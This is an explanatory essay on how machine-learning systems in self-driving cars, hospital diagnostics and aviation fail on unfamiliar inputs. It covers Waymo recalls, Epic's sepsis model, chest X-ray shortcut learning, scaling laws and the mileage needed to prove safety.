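If a driver takes 1.5 seconds to react to the car ahead braking, then brakes equally hard, a brief drop of 15 mph shortens the gap between them by 10 m. A complete stop shortens it by 17 m from 25 mph and by 44 m from 65 mph. A driver following one second behind at 65 mph has a gap of only 29 m, so the brief drop is frightening but the full stop causes a crash. A lorry that brakes less sharply than the car ahead needs even more room.

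The record fits this calculation fairly well. In the Tesla investigation that the US regulator, NHTSA, closed in the summer of 2026, drivers typically reported that their cars slowed by 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at highway speed, often on sunny roads with shadows. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) counts about 25,900 incidents but no collisions. Some of the behaviour coincided with Tesla's switch to using only cameras. After software updates in 2022, reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The agency says closing the case does not mean it has ruled out a defect.

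Heavy trucks have a worse record. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) covers an estimated 250,000 Daimler trucks whose emergency braking may activate when nothing is in the way. The manufacturer says the vast majority of false activations are very brief and reduce speed by 5 mph. Of the 347 reports, 24 involve a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a death. NHTSA was still investigating how often the fault occurs and how dangerous it is. These systems have a much narrower job than a self-driving model, but their false braking affects the traffic behind in the same way.

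The evidence for fully self-driving cars is older and less direct. IEEE Spectrum's essay put their rate of rear-end collisions at roughly twice that of human drivers, but that figure doesn't show how many of the crashes followed needless braking.

Regulators have started to test for both errors. The emergency-braking standard that NHTSA issued in 2024 includes test procedures for false activation and for detecting pedestrians. Carmakers have until September 2029 to comply, but *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that lawsuits and a government freeze have left it unclear when, or in what form, the standard will take effect.

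Braking at the slightest doubt is therefore not enough to make a system safe. In the earlier example of a dark shape that might be a pedestrian, the threshold for braking was a probability of about 0.1%. If a lorry close behind makes a false alarm 50 times as harmful, the threshold rises to nearly 5%. The harm from a false alarm and the harm from a missed pedestrian both depend on speed and traffic, so one fixed threshold won't suit every road.

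Braking lightly while the system is still uncertain is a better compromise. In the 65 mph example, if the car brakes at 2 m/s² during the extra half second the model needs to recognise the obstacle, it hits the obstacle at 27 mph instead of 32. If the alarm is false, the gap to the car behind shrinks by only about 1.5 m.

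## Does the same failure occur in hospitals and aircraft?

The same failure occurs in hospitals, where models have lost accuracy at new sites, partly for the same reasons as on the road. A medical error usually takes hours to do harm instead of seconds, but it can also go unnoticed for years. There is much less evidence from aircraft, because regulators are starting with machine-learning components whose failure would do little harm.

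### X-rays that reveal their hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a network on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They measured its AUC, the chance that it gives a random patient with pneumonia a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The network's AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

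Most of this drop in score occurred because the first test mixed images from two hospitals, which made it too easy, rather than because the network lost skill at an unfamiliar hospital. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images, so ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at anyone's lungs, gives an AUC of 0.861. On each hospital's images separately, the network scored only 0.805 and 0.733. It did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals it was trained on.

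Zech and colleagues trained a second network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but most other parts of the image also revealed the hospital. Within Mount Sinai, a network distinguished ward X-rays from emergency-department ones every time. The two departments used scanners from different makers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards.

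To find out whether this does real damage, the researchers built training sets with the same overall rate of pneumonia but different rates at each hospital. When the rates were equal, the AUC was 0.739 at the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When 99% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, it was 0.899 at the training hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. The shortcut raised the test score and apparently made the network worse at a new hospital. (Only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the Indiana figures are rough.)

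A model can also lose accuracy within a single institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, studied a network for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on another set from the same institution, whose collection period ended 11 months later.

Testing at other hospitals won't catch every shortcut, either. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so many X-rays of collapsed lungs show a tube. Zech and colleagues warn that a network may learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. It could then score well at many hospitals and still miss a collapsed lung in a new emergency patient who has no tube yet.

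### Two definitions of sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic, which makes medical-records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic had built the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems.

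Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined results covering 922,754 patients and found a similar average of 0.65.

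Unfamiliar patients explain only part of this gap. Epic defined sepsis by billing codes, while the Michigan researchers used clinical criteria. One of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but its definition was imprecise, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. This difference is closer to concept shift, because the same patient record can count as sepsis under one definition and not the other.

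The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the score could rise without adding to what the doctor knew. The score would also depend on how quickly doctors at a given hospital tend to order antibiotics.

### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022 that fixed some of these problems and that each health system can retrain on its own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems and found that it outperformed the original at all four.

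| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The thresholds, on a scale from 0 to 100, differ so much that one hospital can't safely copy another's. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases. The last row is there because the model can't reliably score a patient in the first hour without a blood count, and hospitals differ in how quickly they run one.

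All four systems had retrained the model on their own past patients, so it probably didn't score lower at Michigan and Oregon because the patients were unfamiliar to it. Those two sites are referral centres with more complex patients, and more of their sepsis cases begin after admission, which makes sepsis harder to predict. The study can't show how well the model would work at a hospital that skipped the retraining.

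Other recent models vary in the same way. *Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis*, a 2026 review of 235 models, found an average AUC of 0.79 on outside data, with very large differences between studies. It also found that few of the models had been rigorously tested on outside data.

### Software that engineers can trace

Aviation engineers traditionally have to specify what software will do before they write it. They derive requirements for each system and part from those for the whole aircraft, then write code to meet them. Every piece of code must trace back to a requirement, and tests must confirm that the requirement is met. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* explains that machine learning prevents this tracing. A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, and nobody can trace thousands of weights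 to the requirements they are supposed to meet.

Code coverage, a standard check on ordinary software, also becomes useless for neural networks. Testers measure how much of the code their tests have run, because a part that never ran could contain an undetected fault. But Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input to a neural network uses all its neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

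In *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025), the engineer George Pappas says that machine-learning researchers may be happy with 95% or 97% accuracy, while safety-critical systems need error rates of about one in a billion. At ten decisions a second, 97% accuracy means 1,080 errors an hour, and one error in a billion decisions means about one error every three years of continuous running. Pappas adds that safety engineers restrict where a system operates until it is safe enough, whereas machine-learning researchers try to build models that work everywhere.

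### Starting with cruise altitudes

European and US regulators both follow the safety engineers' approach, but in different orders. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing general guidance first. Applicants must define the conditions in which a learned component will operate, show that its training data represent those conditions, and put a measurable limit on how much worse it may do on new inputs. At first, EASA will accept only components that finish learning before they fly and whose failure could not be "catastrophic" or "hazardous", the two most serious of aviation's five categories of failure.

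EASA (2026) also suggests that regulators ask what a system should not be used for, whether its tests cover abnormal conditions and edge cases, and how its operator will notice if incoming data drift away from the training data. Much of this is unsettled. EASA proposed detailed specifications in November 2025, and in June 2026 it published draft guidance that extends to systems with no person present (EASA, 2026). *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) argues that EASA gives developers little help in defining a network's operating conditions.

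The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, describe a small Collins network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins chose it because a bad recommendation would have only minor consequences. The company gave the FAA a description of the network's operating conditions, its training data and its test results, and the two agreed on what evidence would count as proof of safety.

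This case is much easier than driving. The network replaces a slower conventional algorithm, so engineers can presumably calculate the right answer for any input. It probably also needs only a few numbers, such as weight and air temperature. Five inputs with 20 values each make 3.2 million combinations, and a computer can test them all. Nobody can test every possible camera image, and no slower algorithm gives the right answer for every street.

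The FAA expects the maker of a learned component to monitor it in service. If flying conditions move outside the range the maker originally considered, the maker has to deal with that as it would for any other aircraft system. It may use flight data to train a better version, but the new version needs its own safety assurance.

### Hours instead of seconds

The settings differ in how quickly an error does harm, who can catch it, whether it affects later inputs, and what people can do without the model.

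| | Time before harm | Who reviews the output | Effect on later inputs | Without the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless car | often seconds | nobody in the car | changes the next image | slow down or stop, if that is safe |
| Sepsis alert | usually hours | doctor or nurse | changes tests and treatment | ordinary care |
| X-ray reader | usually hours or days | a radiologist, if the hospital requires it | little effect on the next patient | the radiologist reads the image unaided |
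| Cruise-altitude adviser | usually minutes or more | pilot | changes the altitude, if the pilot agrees | the pilot chooses |

At the four health systems, Epic's newer model typically gave its first alert between 1.9 and 10.3 hours before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. In the Tempe crash, 5.6 seconds passed between first detection and impact.

Extra time helps only if people use it well. Staff have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that will begin within 12 hours, so they have good reason to start ignoring the alerts. Silencing repeat alerts reduces the number but doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate. EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and the FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) adds that pilots can come to rely too much on automation and lose practice at doing the task themselves. Review also works much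 better for false alarms than for misses, because a missed patient triggers no alert to review.

Hospitals have feedback too, but unlike in steering, one error doesn't make the next more likely, because a sepsis model assesses each new patient separately. The feedback can instead distort the measurement of the model's accuracy. The study of the newer model counted patients as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert that prompts a doctor to do both can therefore help make itself count as correct. And if the model and the doctors both miss a patient, who then never gets treatment, the study doesn't count that patient as a miss. Sepsis rates didn't change noticeably after the new model arrived, so alerts probably didn't inflate its measured accuracy much, but the rates are little evidence of how many patients both the model and the doctors missed.

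An aircraft in flight cannot pull over as a car can, so if a learned component fails, a pilot or a conventional system has to take over and keep flying. The FAA notes that aircraft occasionally meet conditions that nobody planned for, and that pilots have traditionally dealt with them. When a task is fully automated and the pilot cannot perform it, the FAA says the automation must respond appropriately in "all possible operational conditions", a standard that no learned driving model comes close to meeting.

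### Ten more missed patients

A car crash is obvious, but a patient who deteriorates because an alert never came looks much like any other deteriorating patient. People notice the error only when they count how many of these patients the system missed.

Suppose a hospital has ten cases of sepsis a week, and a change of laboratory equipment lowers the share that its model catches from 60% to 50%. In one week, the model would catch about five cases instead of six, a difference that could easily be chance. After ten weeks, it would have caught about 50 instead of the expected 60, which is just enough to suggest that something is wrong. By then it would have missed about ten additional patients, and the hospital could recognize the drop only if someone had kept a correct tally from the start.

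Health systems commonly adopt such tools without testing them on their own patients, according to a 2026 study by Wong and colleagues. Epic released its original model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals were using it by the time the Michigan results appeared in 2021. About 7% of the hospital stays in the Michigan study involved sepsis, and the model missed two-thirds of these, well over 1,500 at one health system. Doctors will have recognised many of those cases themselves, which limited the harm but also made the model's failures harder to notice. In August 2025, more than 100 health-care organisations were still using the original version.

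## Do more data and larger models cure the problem?

Driving models get better on average with more data and larger size, including in closed-loop tests, but they still make serious mistakes in rare situations. Each further halving of the error requires multiplying the computing power. Waymo's cars kept making some mistakes even after the company found them and made fixes for them, although unfamiliar inputs were probably not the only cause.

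### 447,000 hours of driving

Some of the best evidence that scale helps comes from Waymo. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 models of different sizes, the largest with 118 million parameters. Their data covered 447,000 hours of driving by the company's safety drivers. Each model received the road layout, the traffic lights and five seconds of movement by nearby road users, and predicted how eight of those road users would move over the next 11 seconds.

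The models' loss fell steadily as the researchers increased the computing power used for training more than a hundredfold. They then briefly retrained the models to control a simulated car for 30 seconds at a time. A run failed if the car collided or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Failures also fell with more computing power.

This seems to conflict with the nuPlan results, where the planner with the best open-loop score was one of the worst at driving. Baniodeh and colleagues explain that earlier studies compared different designs, while they changed only the scale of one simple design. A larger version of the same model can therefore improve on both kinds of test, even if open-loop scores are a poor way to choose between designs.

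Scaling also looks practical for a car. For the same amount of training computation, the best driving model had about a fiftieth as many parameters as the best language model, so it can run quickly on board. Some of the data can come from watching other people drive. Ten miles of other road users' movements taught the models about as much as two or three miles of the Waymo car's own driving. (Waymo's cars made all of these recordings, so footage from elsewhere might be less useful.)

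Supporters of scale can also point out that networks trained on huge image collections produced the pretrained visual features that greatly improved driving in unfamiliar conditions. And Waymo can send a correction to thousands of cars within days, whereas a person who learns from a mistake improves only their own driving.

### The price of the next halving

Baniodeh and colleagues found that the loss followed a power law. In its simplest form, the error E falls with the computing power C as

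E = k × C^(−b)

where k and b are constants that researchers fit to their results. To halve E, engineers have to multiply C by 2^(1/b). That is 4 times as much computing power if b is 0.5, 32 times if b is 0.2 and 1,024 times if b is 0.1.

If b = 0.2, for example, multiplying the computing power by 32 halves the number of errors. A model that makes 800 errors on some test would make 400 after one such increase, 200 after a second and 100 after a third. Reducing the errors to an eighth would therefore take 32,768 times the computing power.

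The data has to grow as well. In the Waymo study, the best number of training examples and the best model size grew in proportion to C^0.44 and C^0.63 respectively, where C is computing power. Making the best use of 32 times the computing power would take about 4.6 times as many examples and a model about nine times as large. If the hours of driving grew in proportion to the number of examples, 447,000 hours would become about two million.

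The simple formula is also slightly too optimistic. The loss began to level off at the high end, and the results fitted better with a constant added:

E = k × C^(−b) + E∞

No amount of computing power reduces the error below E∞. Suppose that 30 of a model's 100 failures come from this constant. To get down to 50 failures, engineers must cut the other 70 to 20, which takes about 525 times the computing power when b is 0.2.

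Driving can become safer even if the loss can't fall below a certain constant. If another driver at a junction could turn either way, even a perfect model can't predict which, but a car can drive safely by allowing for both. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that much of the constant comes from their limited data, overlapping examples and the simple scene descriptions given to the models, so richer inputs might lower it.

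The closed-loop failures also fitted a curve with a constant. But they include runs in which the car was merely slower or faster than the human, so the curve doesn't show how quickly collisions fall. Baniodeh and colleagues also say that their range of computing power is too narrow to establish a power law for driving performance.

### A better average with the same rare failures

A model's average error rate can fall sharply while a dangerous failure stays just as common. Suppose a model makes 1,000 errors per million decisions, and 10 of them occur in a rare situation that it never learns to handle. If scaling halves the other 990 errors three times, the total falls by 87%, to about 134. The 10 errors in the rare situation remain, and they now make up 7.5% of the total instead of 1%.

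This example may be too pessimistic, because error in rare situations can also fall with scale. Suppose instead that the error in each kind of situation falls as a power law in the number of examples of that kind, with an exponent of 0.2. A situation 10,000 times rarer than a common one then has about 6.3 times the error. Both errors fall at the same rate as the data grows, but the company must collect 10,000 times as much ordinary driving as it has now to bring the rare situation's error down to the common one's present level.

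Collecting rare scenes on purpose is much cheaper, if engineers know what to look for. In a 2024 scaling study summarised by Baniodeh and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues got large gains by increasing the share of rare scenes in 30,000 hours of driving data.

The set of rare situations also changes as the data grows. Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in three areas in November 2025 and added Miami and Austin during 2026. Each new city or type of road adds situations that were rare in earlier driving. Road crews put cones in new places every night, and a software update can make a car mishandle a situation it used to handle well.

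### A plateau after 50 hours

In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) found much earlier limits to pure imitation. They trained a model to copy human drivers, using up to about 90,000 recorded nine-second scenes. Its closed-loop results approached a plateau after about 20,000 scenes, or 50 hours of driving.

That is a tiny amount of data next to Waymo's 447,000 hours. Baniodeh and colleagues also enlarged their models as they added data, whereas Jeon and colleagues describe increasing only the data. The plateau is therefore evidence that more recordings stop helping a particular small model, but it is weak evidence about imitation at Waymo's scale.

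A model trained by reinforcement learning did better with less data. It learned by trial and error in a simulator, where training strengthened the actions that led to high rewards. With at most 10,000 scenes, it collided and left the road much less often than the imitator, and covered 99% of the distance to its goals. One likely reason is that it practised recovering from its own mistakes. But the simulated roads had no traffic lights or overpasses, so the test was easier than real driving in that respect.

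Jeon and colleagues then examined what the models had learned about other vehicles. They used *linear probes*, simple classifiers trained to predict a particular fact, such as where another car will be in two seconds, from a network's internal activity. With more training data, the models became better at ignoring distant, irrelevant vehicles but still struggled to identify the relevant ones. In simulated near-collisions, information about the critical vehicle often appeared too late.

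The models also drove worse when the researchers removed other vehicles at random, although an emptier road should be easier. The models had apparently learned to use the surrounding traffic as a shortcut.

When the researchers altered a network's internal activity to correct its prediction for another vehicle, the plan they read from the network usually became safer. A real car has no one to supply the correct prediction, but the result suggests that better prediction could prevent some collisions even without a new way of planning.

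### Reasoning about a blocked lane

Language models are trained on text that describes far more road accidents, floods and police officers than any driving dataset shows. SteerVLA is meant to use that knowledge by having a language model give instructions to a second model that drives. In one simulated scene with an accident blocking the lane, the system slowed, waited for a gap in the traffic and merged.

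Gao and colleagues compared SteerVLA with SimLingo, which uses a single language-based network. SteerVLA scored 4.77 points higher on the whole Bench2Drive benchmark and 8.04 points higher on 11 long-tail scenarios, including construction zones and accidents. Splitting the system into two models accounted for 2.87 points of the overall gain, and training on more detailed instructions and scene descriptions accounted for the other 1.90.

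SteerVLA's gain was larger on difficult scenes, as expected if reasoning helps there. But repeated runs of one model on this benchmark can differ by about 5 points, so the overall gain could be partly chance. These scenarios are also rare on real roads but may not be rare in the simulator's training data, where construction sites are a standard feature. The results therefore don't show how well SteerVLA would handle something entirely new.

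General knowledge doesn't always lead to the right action. Gao and colleagues showed a construction site to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a general-purpose model from Google. It described the scene roughly correctly but struggled to work out what the car should do next. In another test, SimLingo correctly produced an instruction to slow down behind a vehicle, but braked too late and hit it.

On recordings of real driving, SteerVLA performed only about as well as existing methods, even with larger language models. The simulator version uses models with about a billion parameters each, which is very small by 2026 standards. Larger models might reason better, but the small ones already take 2.5 seconds per decision, and faster software would have to offset any added delay.

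### Stopping for the school bus, then driving on

Waymo's record shows how well a company with a large fleet can repair a failure it knows about. In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and wait until the lights turn off. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do this.

The cars had usually recognised the bus. Waymo reports in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that cars which were stopping or had already stopped moved off again because the software calculated that they might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. The feature that keeps cars out of the way of buses already existed, but it caused this fault only after a software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions.

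Waymo sent a correction to all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and announced a recall in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations for this behaviour and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, saying that high safety standards mean "recognizing when our behavior should be better".

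The school district in Austin, Texas, was not satisfied. It had recorded 19 violations, five of them after Waymo wrote on 5 November to reassure it about software updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. The rollout took 12 days, so some of the cars in those five cases may not have received the correction yet, but that delay can't explain the violations in January.

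Ekbatani (2026), in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, reports that the district also tried to help Waymo, which tested its software on the district's buses in December. This appears to be the unsuccessful training attempt that Koopman cites. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations, and it again asked Waymo to stop driving at the times its pupils use the buses.

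At least one of the January incidents had a different cause, so repairing the prediction software would not have prevented it. Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* reports that a car stopped behind a school bus but drove on after a remote human agent wrongly confirmed that no children were present.

In November 2026, NHTSA began to review whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the repair. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. If so, the later repairs may have worked, but a violation leads to a citation only if someone sees and reports it. The counts also leave out how often the cars stopped correctly, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

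### Slowing down for deep water

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its system detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car only slowed down before driving in.

Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. The interim remedy, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), reduced the operational design domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that might flood. It did not teach the system to stop. In a letter acknowledging the recall, NHTSA told Waymo that it still had to describe a final remedy.

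A restriction of this kind can take effect the same day without the model learning anything, but it requires predicting where the water will be. Waymo applied the restrictions on 20 April but paused service in parts of Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

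Waymo said in a statement printed in IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* that it had identified "an area of improvement" and was working on additional software safeguards. It added that it provides more than half a million trips a week in some of the country's most challenging driving environments.

### Into the closed lane again

Waymo's freeway failures are the clearest case of a problem returning after a fix. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane.

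Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says that the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise construction zones, or both. The new software improved recognition, gave construction zones a higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help. It began returning to freeways on 25 June, and all its driverless cars had the update by 29 June.

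The problem came back between 1 October and 6 November, when eight Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong on Waymo's later recall filing. Three cars drove into a construction zone on US Route 101 on 5 November. Waymo narrowed the conditions for freeway driving on 6 November, but three more entered a closed lane on 9 November.

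Also on 6 November, a Waymo car in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". To have the ban lifted, Waymo must show that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The company suspended driverless freeway rides in its other markets the same day but continued testing with trained staff behind the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

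Waymo said that the encounters on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions, and called them "largely isolated incidents". It had 13 recorded entries in just over five weeks in the spring and 11 in just under six weeks in the autumn, so the June repair was not enough. The counts are similar, but the repair may still have helped. Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring and had added Austin's freeways by the autumn, and the number of closures that its cars handled correctly isn't known.

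On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy for it the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

The other concerns police officers directing traffic by hand, and Waymo had completed that update on 6 November. In May, a car correctly stopped for an officer, but passing vehicles then blocked its view of him. When the junction ahead cleared, the car drove on without permission and hit another vehicle. Its software had not kept the officer's instruction in memory, a fault similar to the one in Tempe, where Uber's software discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions.

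### Were these inputs really unfamiliar?

Most of these failures don't fit the simple picture of a model that meets something strange and fails to recognise it.

| Situation | What the system detected | Fault according to Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| School bus | the bus | gave too much weight to staying out of its way |
| Flooded road | water that might be too deep | slowed but did not stop |
| Construction zone, spring 2026 | not always the zone | missed the zone, wrong priorities, or both |
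| Officer directing traffic | the signal to stop | did not keep the signal in memory |

School buses are common, and the fault appeared only after a software update, so the situation itself was probably not out of distribution. But the update may have created a distribution shift inside the system. The feature that kept cars out of the way of buses began to receive predictions that differed from those its engineers had tested it with, although the road looked the same.

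Construction zones are more plausibly unfamiliar, since their layouts vary so much, but the Waymo recordings in the 2025 scaling study included them, along with road closures, emergency vehicles and freeways. That study used research models, so the data used to train the cars' own software may differ. In WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, says the difficulty is context, because an automated vehicle can identify everything on the road and still often fail to understand the situation. He also says the data show that such vehicles are safer than human drivers.

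Detecting a hazard doesn't rule out an out-of-distribution failure, because the planner may never have learned how to respond to it. In Fail2Drive, one model detected a vehicle across the road and still planned to continue at full speed. Waymo's flooded road could be a similar case, or engineers may have set the threshold for stopping too high. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because Waymo doesn't say in its filings which of its system's priorities come from training and which from rules people wrote.

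The remedy depends on why the car fails. More examples of closed lanes should help a model that can't recognise one. If engineers have ranked the hazards wrongly, they need to change the ranking, and more data would only help them notice the mistake. More recordings of good driving may also do little for a car that has already entered a closed lane, because they rarely show how to leave one.

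## How can anyone show that dangerous failures are rare enough?

A company can measure how often its cars injure people by driving enough miles and counting the injury crashes, and Waymo has good evidence of this kind for city streets in five areas. Deaths are much rarer, so measuring their rate this way takes far longer. Companies therefore also rely on simulations, near misses and written safety arguments, but none of these can rule out a dangerous situation that nobody thought of.

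### The rule of three

Suppose a fleet drives n miles without a death. Its true death rate isn't necessarily zero, but it probably isn't very high either. If the chance of a death in any one mile is r, the chance of driving n miles without one is

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

The usual upper limit for r is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 gives rn = −ln 0.05 = 2.996, so the limit is about

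3/n

If a fleet drives 100 million miles without a death, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that its death rate is no more than 3 per 100 million miles. They call this the rule of three.

In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a company's cars drive n miles without a death, it can be 95% confident that their death rate is below about 3/n per mile. To show that its cars are no worse than the 2013 average, the company would therefore need about 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the US research institute RAND, that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one death occurred, the limit would rise to about 4.7/n, and the company would need about 435 million miles.

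The target death rate also changes. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the US rate has been between about 1.1 and 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014. At the 2022 rate of 1.34, it would be enough to drive 224 million miles without a death.

### Why a 20% improvement takes billions of miles

Suppose a car is 20% safer than human drivers and its makers want to prove it. Over 275 million miles, human drivers would cause about 3 deaths and the car about 2.4. That difference would be too small to detect, because the actual number of deaths varies by chance, typically by about the square root of the expected number.

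Let H be the human death rate. The expected gap after n miles is 0.2Hn, while the chance variation in the car's deaths is √(0.8Hn). The gap grows faster than the variation, so enough miles will eventually reveal it. For 95% confidence, the gap has to be 1.645 times the variation:

0.2Hn = 1.645 × √(0.8Hn)

This gives Hn = 54, so the cars must drive about 5 billion miles, the distance over which human drivers cause 54 deaths. Even then, the cars have only a 50% chance of passing the test, because bad luck is as likely as good luck. Kalra and Paddock calculate that an 80% chance takes 11 billion miles, and that proving a 5% improvement takes 215 billion.

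Large improvements are much easier to prove. A car that prevents 80% of deaths would have an 87% chance of passing after about 580 million miles. Testing for common events also takes fewer miles than testing for rare ones. At the 2013 rate of reported injuries, 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that a car is no worse than human drivers.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo has about 4,000 cars, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the number of crashes they had, regardless of who was at fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

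| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The counts follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences, and the intervals follow from those counts if we treat the human rate as exactly known. The intervals account for chance but not for errors in the comparison, which could matter more.

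The human figures come from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. They cover passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because dense areas have more crashes. It also counts vehicles in crashes instead of crashes, so a collision between two human drivers counts twice. This is the right comparison, because each of them has had a crash. (In 2022 the US had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles.)

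The largest adjustment is for unreported crashes. Waymo must report even minor injuries to the government, while people fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Waymo therefore divides the human injury rate by 0.68. Without this step, the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The airbag figures don't include this correction and also show an 82% reduction, so the main result doesn't depend on it.

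The serious-injury figure is less certain. Waymo uses police reports to decide which injuries were serious and marks a case as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time, so the true number may be higher than three.

### An independent count

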